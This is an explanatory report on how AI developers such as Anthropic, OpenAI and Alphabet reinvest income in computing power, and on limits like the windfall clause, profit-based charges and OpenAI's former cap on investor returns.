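# Policy and contractual limits on turning AI profits into more computing power

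## How AI income becomes computing power, and where a limit could act

Companies that develop large AI models depend on computing power, or compute, which people measure by the stock of chips, the money spent on them, or the number of operations they perform. The companies sell access to their models and can reinvest the income in more compute instead of paying it out to shareholders or saving it. More compute allows better models and more customers, which bring in more income that the companies can reinvest.

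Companies, governments and researchers have adopted or proposed many rules that bear on this cycle: promises to give away very large profits, caps on what investors may receive, taxes, competition law, licences for large training runs, caps on hardware, and rules on how developers use the chips they have. Some backers of these rules want to slow the leader, meaning the developer with the most compute or the strongest models at a given time, but many do not. A promise to share extreme profits, for example, is a response to concern about who gets the money, and nobody designed it to slow the leader. Whether such a rule would do so anyway, and in time, depends on how developers turn money into chips.

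### From customers to chips and back

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, earns most of its revenue from the consumption of tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Every token takes chip time, so a developer short of chips has to forgo sales. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its November 2026 public share sale that customers consistently want more than its compute can supply.

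The developer then buys chips or rents them from a cloud company that owns data centres. Anthropic has mostly rented. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure expenses, according to the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, buys instead, and its capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter.

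Running chips serve customers, which brings in revenue immediately, and train and test new models, which brings in revenue later if the new models are better. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spends much more on research than on serving customers. 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, put its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion, the cost of serving customers at $3.5 billion, and research and development, including training, at $8.6 billion. In a shorter loop that doesn't involve customers, AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to do this, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

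Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so a rule that takes away income today mostly reduces compute next year or the year after, and does not affect compute the developer has already contracted for. The revenue from each dollar of compute also varies. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute expense in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Expensive short-term rentals explain most of that fall. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Even without a legal limit, income becomes computing power more slowly when chips are expensive or competitors' prices are low.

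### Which money pays for the chips now

People often confuse four sums when they argue about AI profits. The first is revenue, which is what customers pay. The second is revenue minus wages and all other costs except compute, which is the cash a developer could spend on compute from its own operations. The third, reported pre-tax profit, is smaller because accountants also subtract the cost of compute, with timing that depends on whether the firm buys or rents it. The fourth is money from investors and lenders, which is not income but can also buy chips.

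Anthropic's revenue currently covers its compute costs. In the third quarter, revenue was $17.0 billion and compute cost $9.9 billion. The company still reported an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to Sacra, its operations nevertheless generated $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year. Anthropic had also spent little of its investors' money before it went public. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

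Investors' money makes Anthropic's spending commitments credible. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years. Landlords and chip lessors can borrow against these commitments if their own lenders believe Anthropic will pay. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center, because revenue is black on an income statement and a data center is red. A year later Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI and also had these commitments.

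OpenAI relies much more on outside money. It expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and a cash burn (spending minus receipts) of $45 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). If so, it will spend roughly $80 billion, with more than half coming from investors, lenders and past savings. For 2027 the company forecasts $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of burn, which would raise the share of spending covered by customers to nearly three quarters. Some scepticism seems fair, since this year's burn is about 80% above what OpenAI had predicted.

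Alphabet has a large older business to draw on, but it has spent more than even that business brings in. It reported $40.58 billion of operating income for the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*). Its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, leaving it $9.1 billion short, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same period (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). These figures cover the whole company. Much of the profit comes from search advertising, and some of the data centres serve Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic, so Alphabet's profits can help pay for computing power that Anthropic uses.

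Reported profit is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can afford. Alphabet reported a large profit but had no cash left over, while Anthropic had cash coming in despite reporting losses.

### A reference firm that buys, and its twin that rents

For example, a hypothetical firm owns $100 billion of chips that last five years. In one year, it takes in $140 billion of revenue and spends $42 billion on everything other than compute. It spends the remaining $98 billion on new chips, which arrive on the last day of the year.

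Accountants treat a chip as an asset that wears out, so they spread its price evenly over its life instead of subtracting the full price from profit in the year the firm buys it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Depreciation on the $100 billion of existing chips is $20 billion a year, so the firm reports a pre-tax profit of $98 billion minus $20 billion, or $78 billion, even though it has no cash left.

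A hypothetical second firm has the same revenue and other costs, but it owns no chips and spends its $98 billion on renting compute. Rent is an operating cost, so the firm deducts all of it from profit in the year it uses the compute.

| $ billions | Firm that buys | Firm that rents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 140 | 140 |
| Costs other than compute | 42 | 42 |
| Cash available for compute | 98 | 98 |
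| Cash spent on compute | 98 | 98 |
| Compute cost charged against this year's profit | 20 | 98 |
| Reported pre-tax profit | 78 | 0 |

The comparison assumes that both firms spend the same amount, but they may get different amounts of compute. The buyer gets chips it can use for five years, while the renter gets one year's use of what may be a considerably larger stock. The gap in profit also depends on timing. If nothing grew, the buyer's annual depreciation would reach $98 billion after five years of buying $98 billion of chips a year, and it would report no profit, like the renter. But depreciation always lags behind spending at a firm that buys more chips every year, and fast-growing developers are the ones that worry people.

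This matters for any limit based on profit. Under a rule that takes 10% of pre-tax profit, the buyer owes $7.8 billion and the renter owes nothing, although both have just spent $98 billion on compute. At a 50% rate, the buyer owes $39 billion. It cannot reduce that bill by buying more chips before the year ends, because their cost is deducted from profit in later years. But each dollar it moves from purchases to rent for the current year lowers the bill by 50 cents. A renter that would otherwise have made a profit can avoid the charge by spending that profit on compute, so a rule meant to slow such spending could encourage it.

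Tax depreciation schedules can differ from those in published accounts. Expensing lets a firm deduct the full price of equipment in the year it buys it, so the buyer could also reduce its taxable profit to zero.

A drafter could avoid the problem by basing the rule on revenue or on cash before compute spending, each of which is the same for both firms. But the rule would then apply to developers that lose money. A 10% charge on revenue would cost OpenAI about $3.5 billion in 2026, on top of the $45 billion it already has to find. That may be acceptable to someone who wants less compute, but it is harder to defend as a way to share the gains from AI when the developer has none yet.

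Real companies also change how they pay for compute. Anthropic expects a growing share of its compute spending to go to capital expenditure and leases. Depending on the accounting treatment of those leases, its reported profit could rise even if it spends the same amount of cash on compute.

### What makes a limit bind

A limit is binding if it makes the leader acquire or use less compute than it otherwise would. The size of the payment or the strictness of the wording can be a poor guide to how much difference a limit makes. For example, a ceiling of one million chips would not affect the purchases of a developer that planned to buy half a million.

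If the buyer that owes $7.8 billion has no other money, it buys $90.2 billion of chips instead of $98 billion, 8% less, and the limit binds. If it borrows the $7.8 billion, it buys the same chips as before and the limit does not bind, at least until the debt becomes a burden. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, and then raised more than $100 billion from its share sale, so it could easily replace a sum like this. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and, as Dina reported, was still trying in December to close a $20 billion funding round. The same charge might well lead OpenAI to buy fewer chips. A limit that works through money tends to bind first on the company with the least money, which may not be the leading company.

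A limit could act in five places. Taxes and profit-sharing promises act on **profit** by taking part of what the accounts show, with the difficulties just described. Under a limit on **payouts to investors**, a firm can keep the money and spend it on chips. Such a limit could slow reinvestment only indirectly, by making people less willing to invest, and it has little effect while a developer pays no dividends.

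**Supply deals** are a more direct target. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also supply it with compute, compete with it and buy its products (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Broadcom, which designs chips, could provide $42 billion of financing. An authority that blocked or rewrote such deals could cut a developer off from chips it has the money to pay for. It could also improve the developer's access to chips, if the remedy made suppliers serve everyone on equal terms.

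A limit on the **amount of compute** does not depend on a developer's accounts. It applies whether the money came from customers or lenders, and whether the developer bought or rented the computing power. The difficulty is in counting chips and operations, and in keeping the limit sensible as methods improve.

Finally, a rule on the **use of compute** restricts what a developer does with its chips but not how many it owns. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift compute away from research on more capable models and that auditors verify how they divide it. In their illustration, the research share falls from 64% to 19% while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Revenue might even rise under such a rule, giving the developer more money to buy chips, though their use would still be restricted. A related idea is to limit the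 capabilities of the resulting model rather than money or hardware. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers commit not to pass set levels of predictive ability until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data behind the proposal but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

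### Four views of what a limit is for

People who want to share the gains worry that AI could make a few firms and their investors enormously rich. They favour promises, capped returns, taxes or public stakes. Most of them don't object to the leading firm growing, and a larger profit means more to share. A measure can therefore fully achieve their aim without reducing anyone's compute.

People who want to keep markets competitive worry about one firm controlling the chips, cloud capacity or customers that its rivals need. Their tools are merger review, scrutiny of supply deals and rules on equal access. If these work, the leading firm's share of compute falls, but total compute may well grow faster.

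Supporters of limits on compute itself mostly worry that models may improve faster than anyone learns to oversee them. They care directly about whether a limit binds, and many see even a successful one as a way to gain time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposal would gain about a year, which they would use to put something more durable in place.

The remaining view is that there should be no limit. Its supporters regard reinvestment as the ordinary way a useful industry grows, and they expect competition and impatient investors to discipline firms that spend badly. They often add that limiting one country's developers would put another country's developers ahead. On this view, a limit does the most harm when it actually restricts developers, and a promise that doesn't reduce the leader's supply of chips is fairly acceptable.

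## Promising to give away extreme profits: the windfall clause

A windfall clause is a firm's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, turned it into a legal proposal for a contract between an AI developer and a body that would distribute the money. The developer signs while a windfall still looks unlikely, and owes large sums only if it earns one.

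The windfall clause was meant to share the gains from AI. The researchers who proposed it worried that AI could leave many people unable to find paid work through no fault of their own, while most of the new wealth went to the shareholders of a few firms. They hoped that people who expected a share would find the change less frightening, and that signing would let companies back their ethical statements with money. They were not trying to slow the leading firm, and they did not address who should control advanced AI. They also said they were not very confident that firms should adopt the clause.

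### How much a signatory would owe

The payment depends on profit, which O'Keefe and colleagues define as income before income taxes, as a share of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. They had six aims for the formula:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily check whether a signatory has paid what it owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the amount adjusts to the size of the world economy, since a profit that would be astonishing today might be modest in a much richer world.
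- **Adequacy:** the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause.
- **Pre-windfall commitment:** small payments begin well before a windfall. This lets everyone test the arrangement, and makes it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound.
- **Incentive alignment:** a firm that earns more always keeps more.
- **Competitiveness:** signatories can keep up with rivals that have not signed.

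*The Windfall Clause* sketches four brackets as a proof of concept. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round figure for the current world economy.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the firm gives away | The slice in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
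| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. The authors treat the third bracket as the start of a true windfall and found no firm in history whose profits had reached it.

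In the windfall clause's sample case, a firm has profits of 2% of gross world product, or $2.4 trillion today. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion. The total is about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits.

### What today's largest profits would owe

In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing under the clause. Only Saudi Aramco, a state-owned oil company, reached the second bracket.

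Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has now passed the first threshold too. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's net income for the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, on revenue that had doubled in a year. If profit grew steadily at the same pace as revenue, it totaled about $204 billion after tax over the latest four quarters. Assuming a tax rate of 15%, that is about $240 billion before tax, or 0.2% of gross world product. Nvidia would owe 1% of the $120 billion above the threshold. That comes to $1.2 billion, or half a percent of its pre-tax profit. This is a rough estimate, but Nvidia's profit would have to halve, or grow fivefold, to move it into a different bracket.

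It's not clear that the clause would cover Nvidia, since it was meant for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall. The developers that buy the chips would owe much less than Nvidia would. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing, since even their yearly revenue is below $120 billion. Alphabet's third-quarter operating income, multiplied by four, is about $162 billion. On that it would owe around $420 million, which is less than its capital spending per day. The real figure would differ because pre-tax profit also includes gains and losses on investments.

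### Why the clause leaves room for reinvestment

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to keep reinvesting. Under the heading of competitiveness, they wrote that the clause should not reduce a signatory's reinvestment to "unacceptably low levels", because that could harm both the firm and economic growth. They thought a firm in the third bracket could still make enormous investments. They chose a top rate of 50% partly so that even the most profitable firm imaginable would have money left for innovation.

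In the sample case, a firm that would otherwise have spent its whole $2.4 trillion profit on chips could buy about 10% fewer under the clause, ignoring tax. This would be a mild limit, and it would bind only if the firm did not borrow the difference.

*The Windfall Clause* also warns that a firm might make unnecessary capital expenditures to lower its reported profit. It therefore proposes that the total payment rise smoothly with profit. If the total jumped at some threshold, a firm would have good reason to keep its profit just below it. Under the proposed brackets, the firm still keeps 80 cents of the first dollar of profit above 1% of gross world product.

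Even under a smooth formula, a firm can still lower its profit by renting more compute, like the hypothetical renter that reported no profit. In the 20% bracket, each extra dollar of rent lowers this year's payment by 20 cents. If the compute later earns a profit, the clause applies to that profit, so the firm has only postponed the payment. It can keep postponing it for as long as it finds more compute worth renting.

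For a developer that rents its computing power, the clause applies mainly to money the developer has chosen not to reinvest in growth. It may be a sensible way to share gains, but it does little to slow a company that reinvests everything it earns.

### Basing the promise on market value or shares

"The Windfall Clause" lists several other ways to write the formula. It describes one based on market capitalisation, the total value of a firm's shares, as especially promising, because managers can't easily push the share price down without angering shareholders. For example, a charge of 1% of market value (the rate is only for illustration) would have cost Anthropic $15 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its public share sale. Fast-growing developers would owe money much earlier than under a formula based on profit, and spending more on compute wouldn't reduce the bill unless investors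 disliked the spending. But a firm could owe money in a year with no profit and have to pay from savings, loans or new shares, so it may refuse to sign.

In another version, the company gives a nonprofit shares instead of cash once the company's profits or market value pass a set level. It could do this with contingent convertible bonds, which the nonprofit could exchange for shares only after a windfall. Existing shareholders would then own less of the company and receive less of its future profit. Handing over shares would use none of the company's cash, so it could buy as many chips as before. The nonprofit would get money only from dividends or from selling the shares.

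*The Windfall Clause* also considers a cap on the dividends from each share, similar to the limit on investors' returns that OpenAI adopted in 2019.

### Would a firm sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a firm with a realistic chance of a windfall has reason to promise it away, because it may not get to keep the money if it refuses. If one company earned a noticeable part of the world's income while many people lost their jobs, governments would be under great pressure to tax it heavily or seize it. A signatory would also gain goodwill with the public and its own staff immediately, but would pay much later, if ever.

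Low expected cost is also central to the legal case for the clause. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and the courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, ask whether a corporate gift is reasonable. They use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A payment under the clause could be well above that. *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, much as it would judge share options that cost little when granted but later become worth billions.

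"The Windfall Clause" gives an example, in 2010 dollars, of a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, 41 years after it signs. If that happened, the firm would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This result depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and distant. With a 10% chance and a wait of ten years, the same calculation gives about $170 billion. Directors could defend $650 million as money well spent on goodwill, but would struggle to defend $170 billion. The paper describes the project as time-sensitive because a firm becomes less willing to sign as its prospects improve.

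Investors may also prefer a rival that hasn't promised to give away profits, which would leave the more public-spirited firm with less money to compete with. The authors called this a valid concern. Their best answer was the share-based version of the clause, under which the signatory could sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits than the nonprofit's shares. That should help the firm raise money, but the more it raised this way, the less would be left for the nonprofit. The authors accepted that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

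*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to work out when firms would gain by joining. It adapts an earlier model in which firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its system won't cause a disaster. More safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

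The leader chooses its level of safety based on its lead in capability and on enmity, which is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose that every firm has promised to give away a share *p* of the prize, and that *d* measures how bad firms consider the donation compared with a disaster. Losing matters less when the winner has to share, so enmity falls from *e* to:

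*e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*)

If firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. On the model's scale, where winning safely and keeping the whole prize is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.47. Both gain because the pledge raises their chance of surviving to enjoy the prize by enough to outweigh giving up half of it.

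In the model, firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. Once they learn who is ahead, firms that signed rarely prefer having no clause. But a leader that is already far ahead does not gain. With a lead of 0.6 in the same example, it would choose full safety anyway, so the clause would only lower its payoff from 1 to 0.9. Firms must also care about where the money goes. In the main two-firm case, where firms sign before they know their capabilities, promising to give away the entire prize is worthwhile only if *d* is no more than about 0.4.

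These results give some reason to think that a clause could slow a race before anyone paid anything, since firms would take more care when winning was worth less. But Bova and colleagues make two demanding assumptions, that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs and that the winner really pays. Their model also fixes capability from the start, so firms cannot use profits to buy compute, and the results don't show how much the payments themselves would slow reinvestment.

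### Could anyone make the firm pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues considered three ways a signatory might avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so they would write the contract to cover the whole corporate group. It could pay the money to shareholders first, but company law allows dividends only from what remains after a firm's debts, and a binding clause would create such a debt. Or it could sell its AI to a firm that hasn't signed, but they argue that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it.

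The reply about sales works less well if the firm sells early. At today's gross world product, a firm that sold its technology at a $1 trillion profit would still be in the 1% bracket and owe less than $9 billion. The buyer could then earn the windfall and owe nothing.

In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, John Bridge, then a law student, argues that English courts would often fail to provide an adequate remedy if a developer broke its promise. The usual remedy is damages, which is money to put the injured party where it would have been if the contract had been kept. But courts ignore losses that depend on "remote speculation". If a developer broke the contract shortly before a windfall, the recipient would have to persuade a judge that the developer had probably been about to earn more than 1% of the world's output. The developer would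 hold much of the evidence.

A court can instead order the developer to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. English courts generally won't do this if damages seem adequate, as they usually do when the promise was to pay money. They also won't do it if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the developer to break a contract with an innocent third party. A developer that had sold its technology to an honest buyer could therefore be fairly safe from such an order.

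Breaking the promise may therefore be cheaper than keeping it. If the developer owes $251 billion and thinks it has a 50% chance of losing in court, its expected cost of refusing is about $125 billion plus legal fees, assuming the court awards the full amount. Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, though developers would try to appoint sceptics. Another suggestion is for both sides to state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but Bridge thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. A promise of shares looks stronger, because English courts treat some company shares as unique and are more willing to order a firm to hand them over. The easiest promise to enforce may therefore be one of shares, which would take no cash from the developer's compute budget.

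These arguments come from a project that Bridge shelved in 2023, and they cover only English law. A companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, describes English and Delaware law as similar but lists several differences that could make the clause harder to enforce in the United Kingdom. O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic about American law. They argue that the promise would bind the firm, and that a Delaware court wouldn't let a shareholder stop the payments. But that shareholder would be trying to block a willing company, while Bridge's objection concerns a recipient trying to make an unwilling one pay.

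Both analyses assume that the firm obeys the courts. A company with profits above 1% of gross world product would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and could use its money and its AI to defeat or corrupt the legal process. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a country with strong courts, making the firm pay the recipient's legal costs, and giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the firm in court. In a 2019 talk on the proposal, O'Keefe called this an unsolved problem for AI governance in general and did not expect the project to solve it.

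### What companies have promised instead

No AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause by late 2026. O'Keefe said in 2019 that the team had informally pitched the idea at a few places and got generally positive reactions. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, but there is no evidence that it signed a clause.

The Windfall Trust is a proposed organisation that would receive and manage windfall profits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with everyone holding a share from birth. In the recorded talk *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova proposes paying a basic income to the poorest people first, then gradually raising the minimum. The trust would settle where a windfall goes, but it would not oblige any developer to pay.

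Anthropic has come closest to the share-based version. The company plans to commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the valuation of the public share sale, 5% is worth $75 billion, over sixty times what Nvidia would owe for the past year under the 2020 brackets.

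Anthropic would wholly own the fund, and its board would decide whether to add the later shares, whereas under a windfall clause an outside body would have a contract and could sue. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which has also promised to share its gains, had settled how its plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment but found it too abstract to assess.

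The plan probably won't slow Anthropic's reinvestment much. The company gives up money it could have raised by selling those shares and spent on chips, but it can still issue other shares, and no cash has to leave the business until the fund sells its stake or Anthropic pays dividends.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own wealth, Fortune reported in June 2026. Their pledge was worth $112 billion at the share-sale price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). When a founder gives shares to a charity, the shares change hands but the company's cash stays the same. Many employees may also give, although they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, roughly estimates that the wealth created by leading American AI firms could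 add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving (cited in Pollard, 2026).

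## Capping what investors may receive: OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

Nobody has yet tested a windfall clause, but OpenAI spent six years under a related promise. In 2019 it capped the returns an investor could receive, with any excess going to a nonprofit. In October 2025 it replaced investors' capped interests with ordinary shares. The cap determined who would own the gains if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI created the capped company to pay for more compute, and did not design the cap to slow those purchases.

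### How the 2019 structure worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares to investors. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, supercomputers and staff. It set up a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could each share in the profits up to a cap that OpenAI negotiated in advance. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

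An investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If this investor had a right to 1% of the company's payouts, and those payouts were $50 billion a year, the investor would receive $500 million a year for two years. From the third year on, that $500 million would go to the nonprofit instead.

Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its principles, ahead of their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts. But OpenAI warned that it might update the structure as the world changed.

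Later investors got different terms. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the 100-times round, according to Fortune (2019). The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* says that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor concerned, and that in 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cap as "single digits now".

### Why the cap left money for chips

The cap counted only money that OpenAI paid to investors. If the company in the example above keeps the whole $50 billion and buys chips, the investor and the nonprofit receive nothing that year, but the investor can still collect the full $1 billion later. OpenAI could have done this every year without breaking its promise. Even after every investor had reached the cap, the directors could have kept buying chips instead of paying the nonprofit.

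Indirect effects are harder to rule out. The original cap was a fixed multiple of the investment, so an investor who waited longer for the money earned less per year. An investor who received 100 times the investment would earn about 58% a year if the money came after ten years, and about 17% if it came after thirty. With a cap of eight times, the returns would be about 23% and 7%. Investors with low caps therefore had some reason to prefer early payouts to more chips, though they couldn't insist on them, because only directors without stakes voted on payouts.

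Low caps could also have made it harder to raise money. If an investor bought in when OpenAI was worth $100 billion, with returns capped at eight times the investment, they would have nothing more to gain once the company was worth $800 billion, ignoring the effect of new shares. That valuation no longer looks extreme for an AI developer. Some investors probably put in less than they would have without a cap, or demanded better terms. But the realistic alternative in 2019 was a nonprofit funded by donations, which could have bought far less compute than the capped company.

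The caps also probably never moved any profit to the nonprofit, because OpenAI was still spending more than it earned when it abolished them.

### How the caps ended

OpenAI loosened the cap before dropping it. In 2023 The Economist reported that the company had changed its rules so that the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would have reached about 250 times by 2030 and 1,540 times by 2040. The change made the structure friendlier to reinvestment, because the value of the cap would have shrunk less quickly for investors who left their money in the company.

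In December 2024 OpenAI went much further and proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would hold shares but no longer control the company. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, opposed the plan, as did former employees, legal scholars and civil society groups. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, had the power to block it.

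In May 2025, OpenAI conceded on control but still planned to remove the caps. Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. With many strong developers, he preferred a normal structure in which everyone held stock. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because if competition had made enormous profits unlikely, investors subject to the 100-times caps would have lost little to them and had little reason to want them removed. It is more convincing for the single-digit caps, which investors could reach even if no company dominated.

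Money was the more pressing reason. Investors in OpenAI's two previous funding rounds could reportedly take back as much as $26.6 billion if the company failed to end nonprofit control by certain dates. OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft also restricted how it could raise capital until the October 2025 deal, according to Fortune.

Under that deal, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, approximately. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion and called it a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives (Taylor, 2025). The foundation first committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. It will also receive more shares if OpenAI's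 share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, though OpenAI did not disclose how many.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Critics think the nonprofit was badly underpaid. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said that if the company succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would go back to the world. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the caps had already entitled the nonprofit to most of OpenAI's future cash, and that the nonprofit had given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

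Whether the exchange was bad depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The columnist Matt Levine estimated that the old caps totaled about $272 billion, a figure Mowshowitz cites in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The table below uses that estimate and assumes that everyone with a cap would have reached it before the nonprofit received anything. It leaves out later share sales and the extra shares the foundation may receive.

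| Total that OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the old caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is moderately successful, and far worse if it succeeds on the scale the cap was designed for. Mowshowitz considers Levine's estimate too low. If the caps came to $500 billion, the two arrangements would be worth the same to the foundation at about $676 billion.

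Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thinks the loss could plausibly exceed $500 billion. The higher figure would be possible only if investors had undervalued OpenAI. They valued the whole company, including the nonprofit's interest, at about $500 billion at the time, and at that price the nonprofit could not have lost more than $370 billion. Even the lower figure implies that the nonprofit previously owned about three quarters of the company's value.

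The critics' best argument is that OpenAI could have raised new capital by selling uncapped shares while leaving the old caps in place. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might refuse to buy capped interests, but removing the caps on money OpenAI had already received brought in nothing directly. He also does not believe that investors would have demanded refunds, since those who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have been giving up shares in a company worth $500 billion. The likeliest reply is that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement, because Microsoft held contractual rights that stood in the way of new fundraising. That could explain a generous deal for Microsoft, but not for every other early investor.

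The exchange probably removed a future source of pressure on OpenAI to distribute profits rather than spend them on compute. Under the caps, the nonprofit could turn its interest into money for charity mainly by having OpenAI distribute profits, and its board might eventually have wanted cash more than another data centre. The foundation can now sell shares to other investors instead, and its shares, like everyone else's, gain value when reinvestment succeeds.

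### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection to the deal, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose it in court, both after obtaining concessions. Their job was to protect charitable assets and the nonprofit's mission. Bonta also mentioned safety and OpenAI's promise to stay in California.

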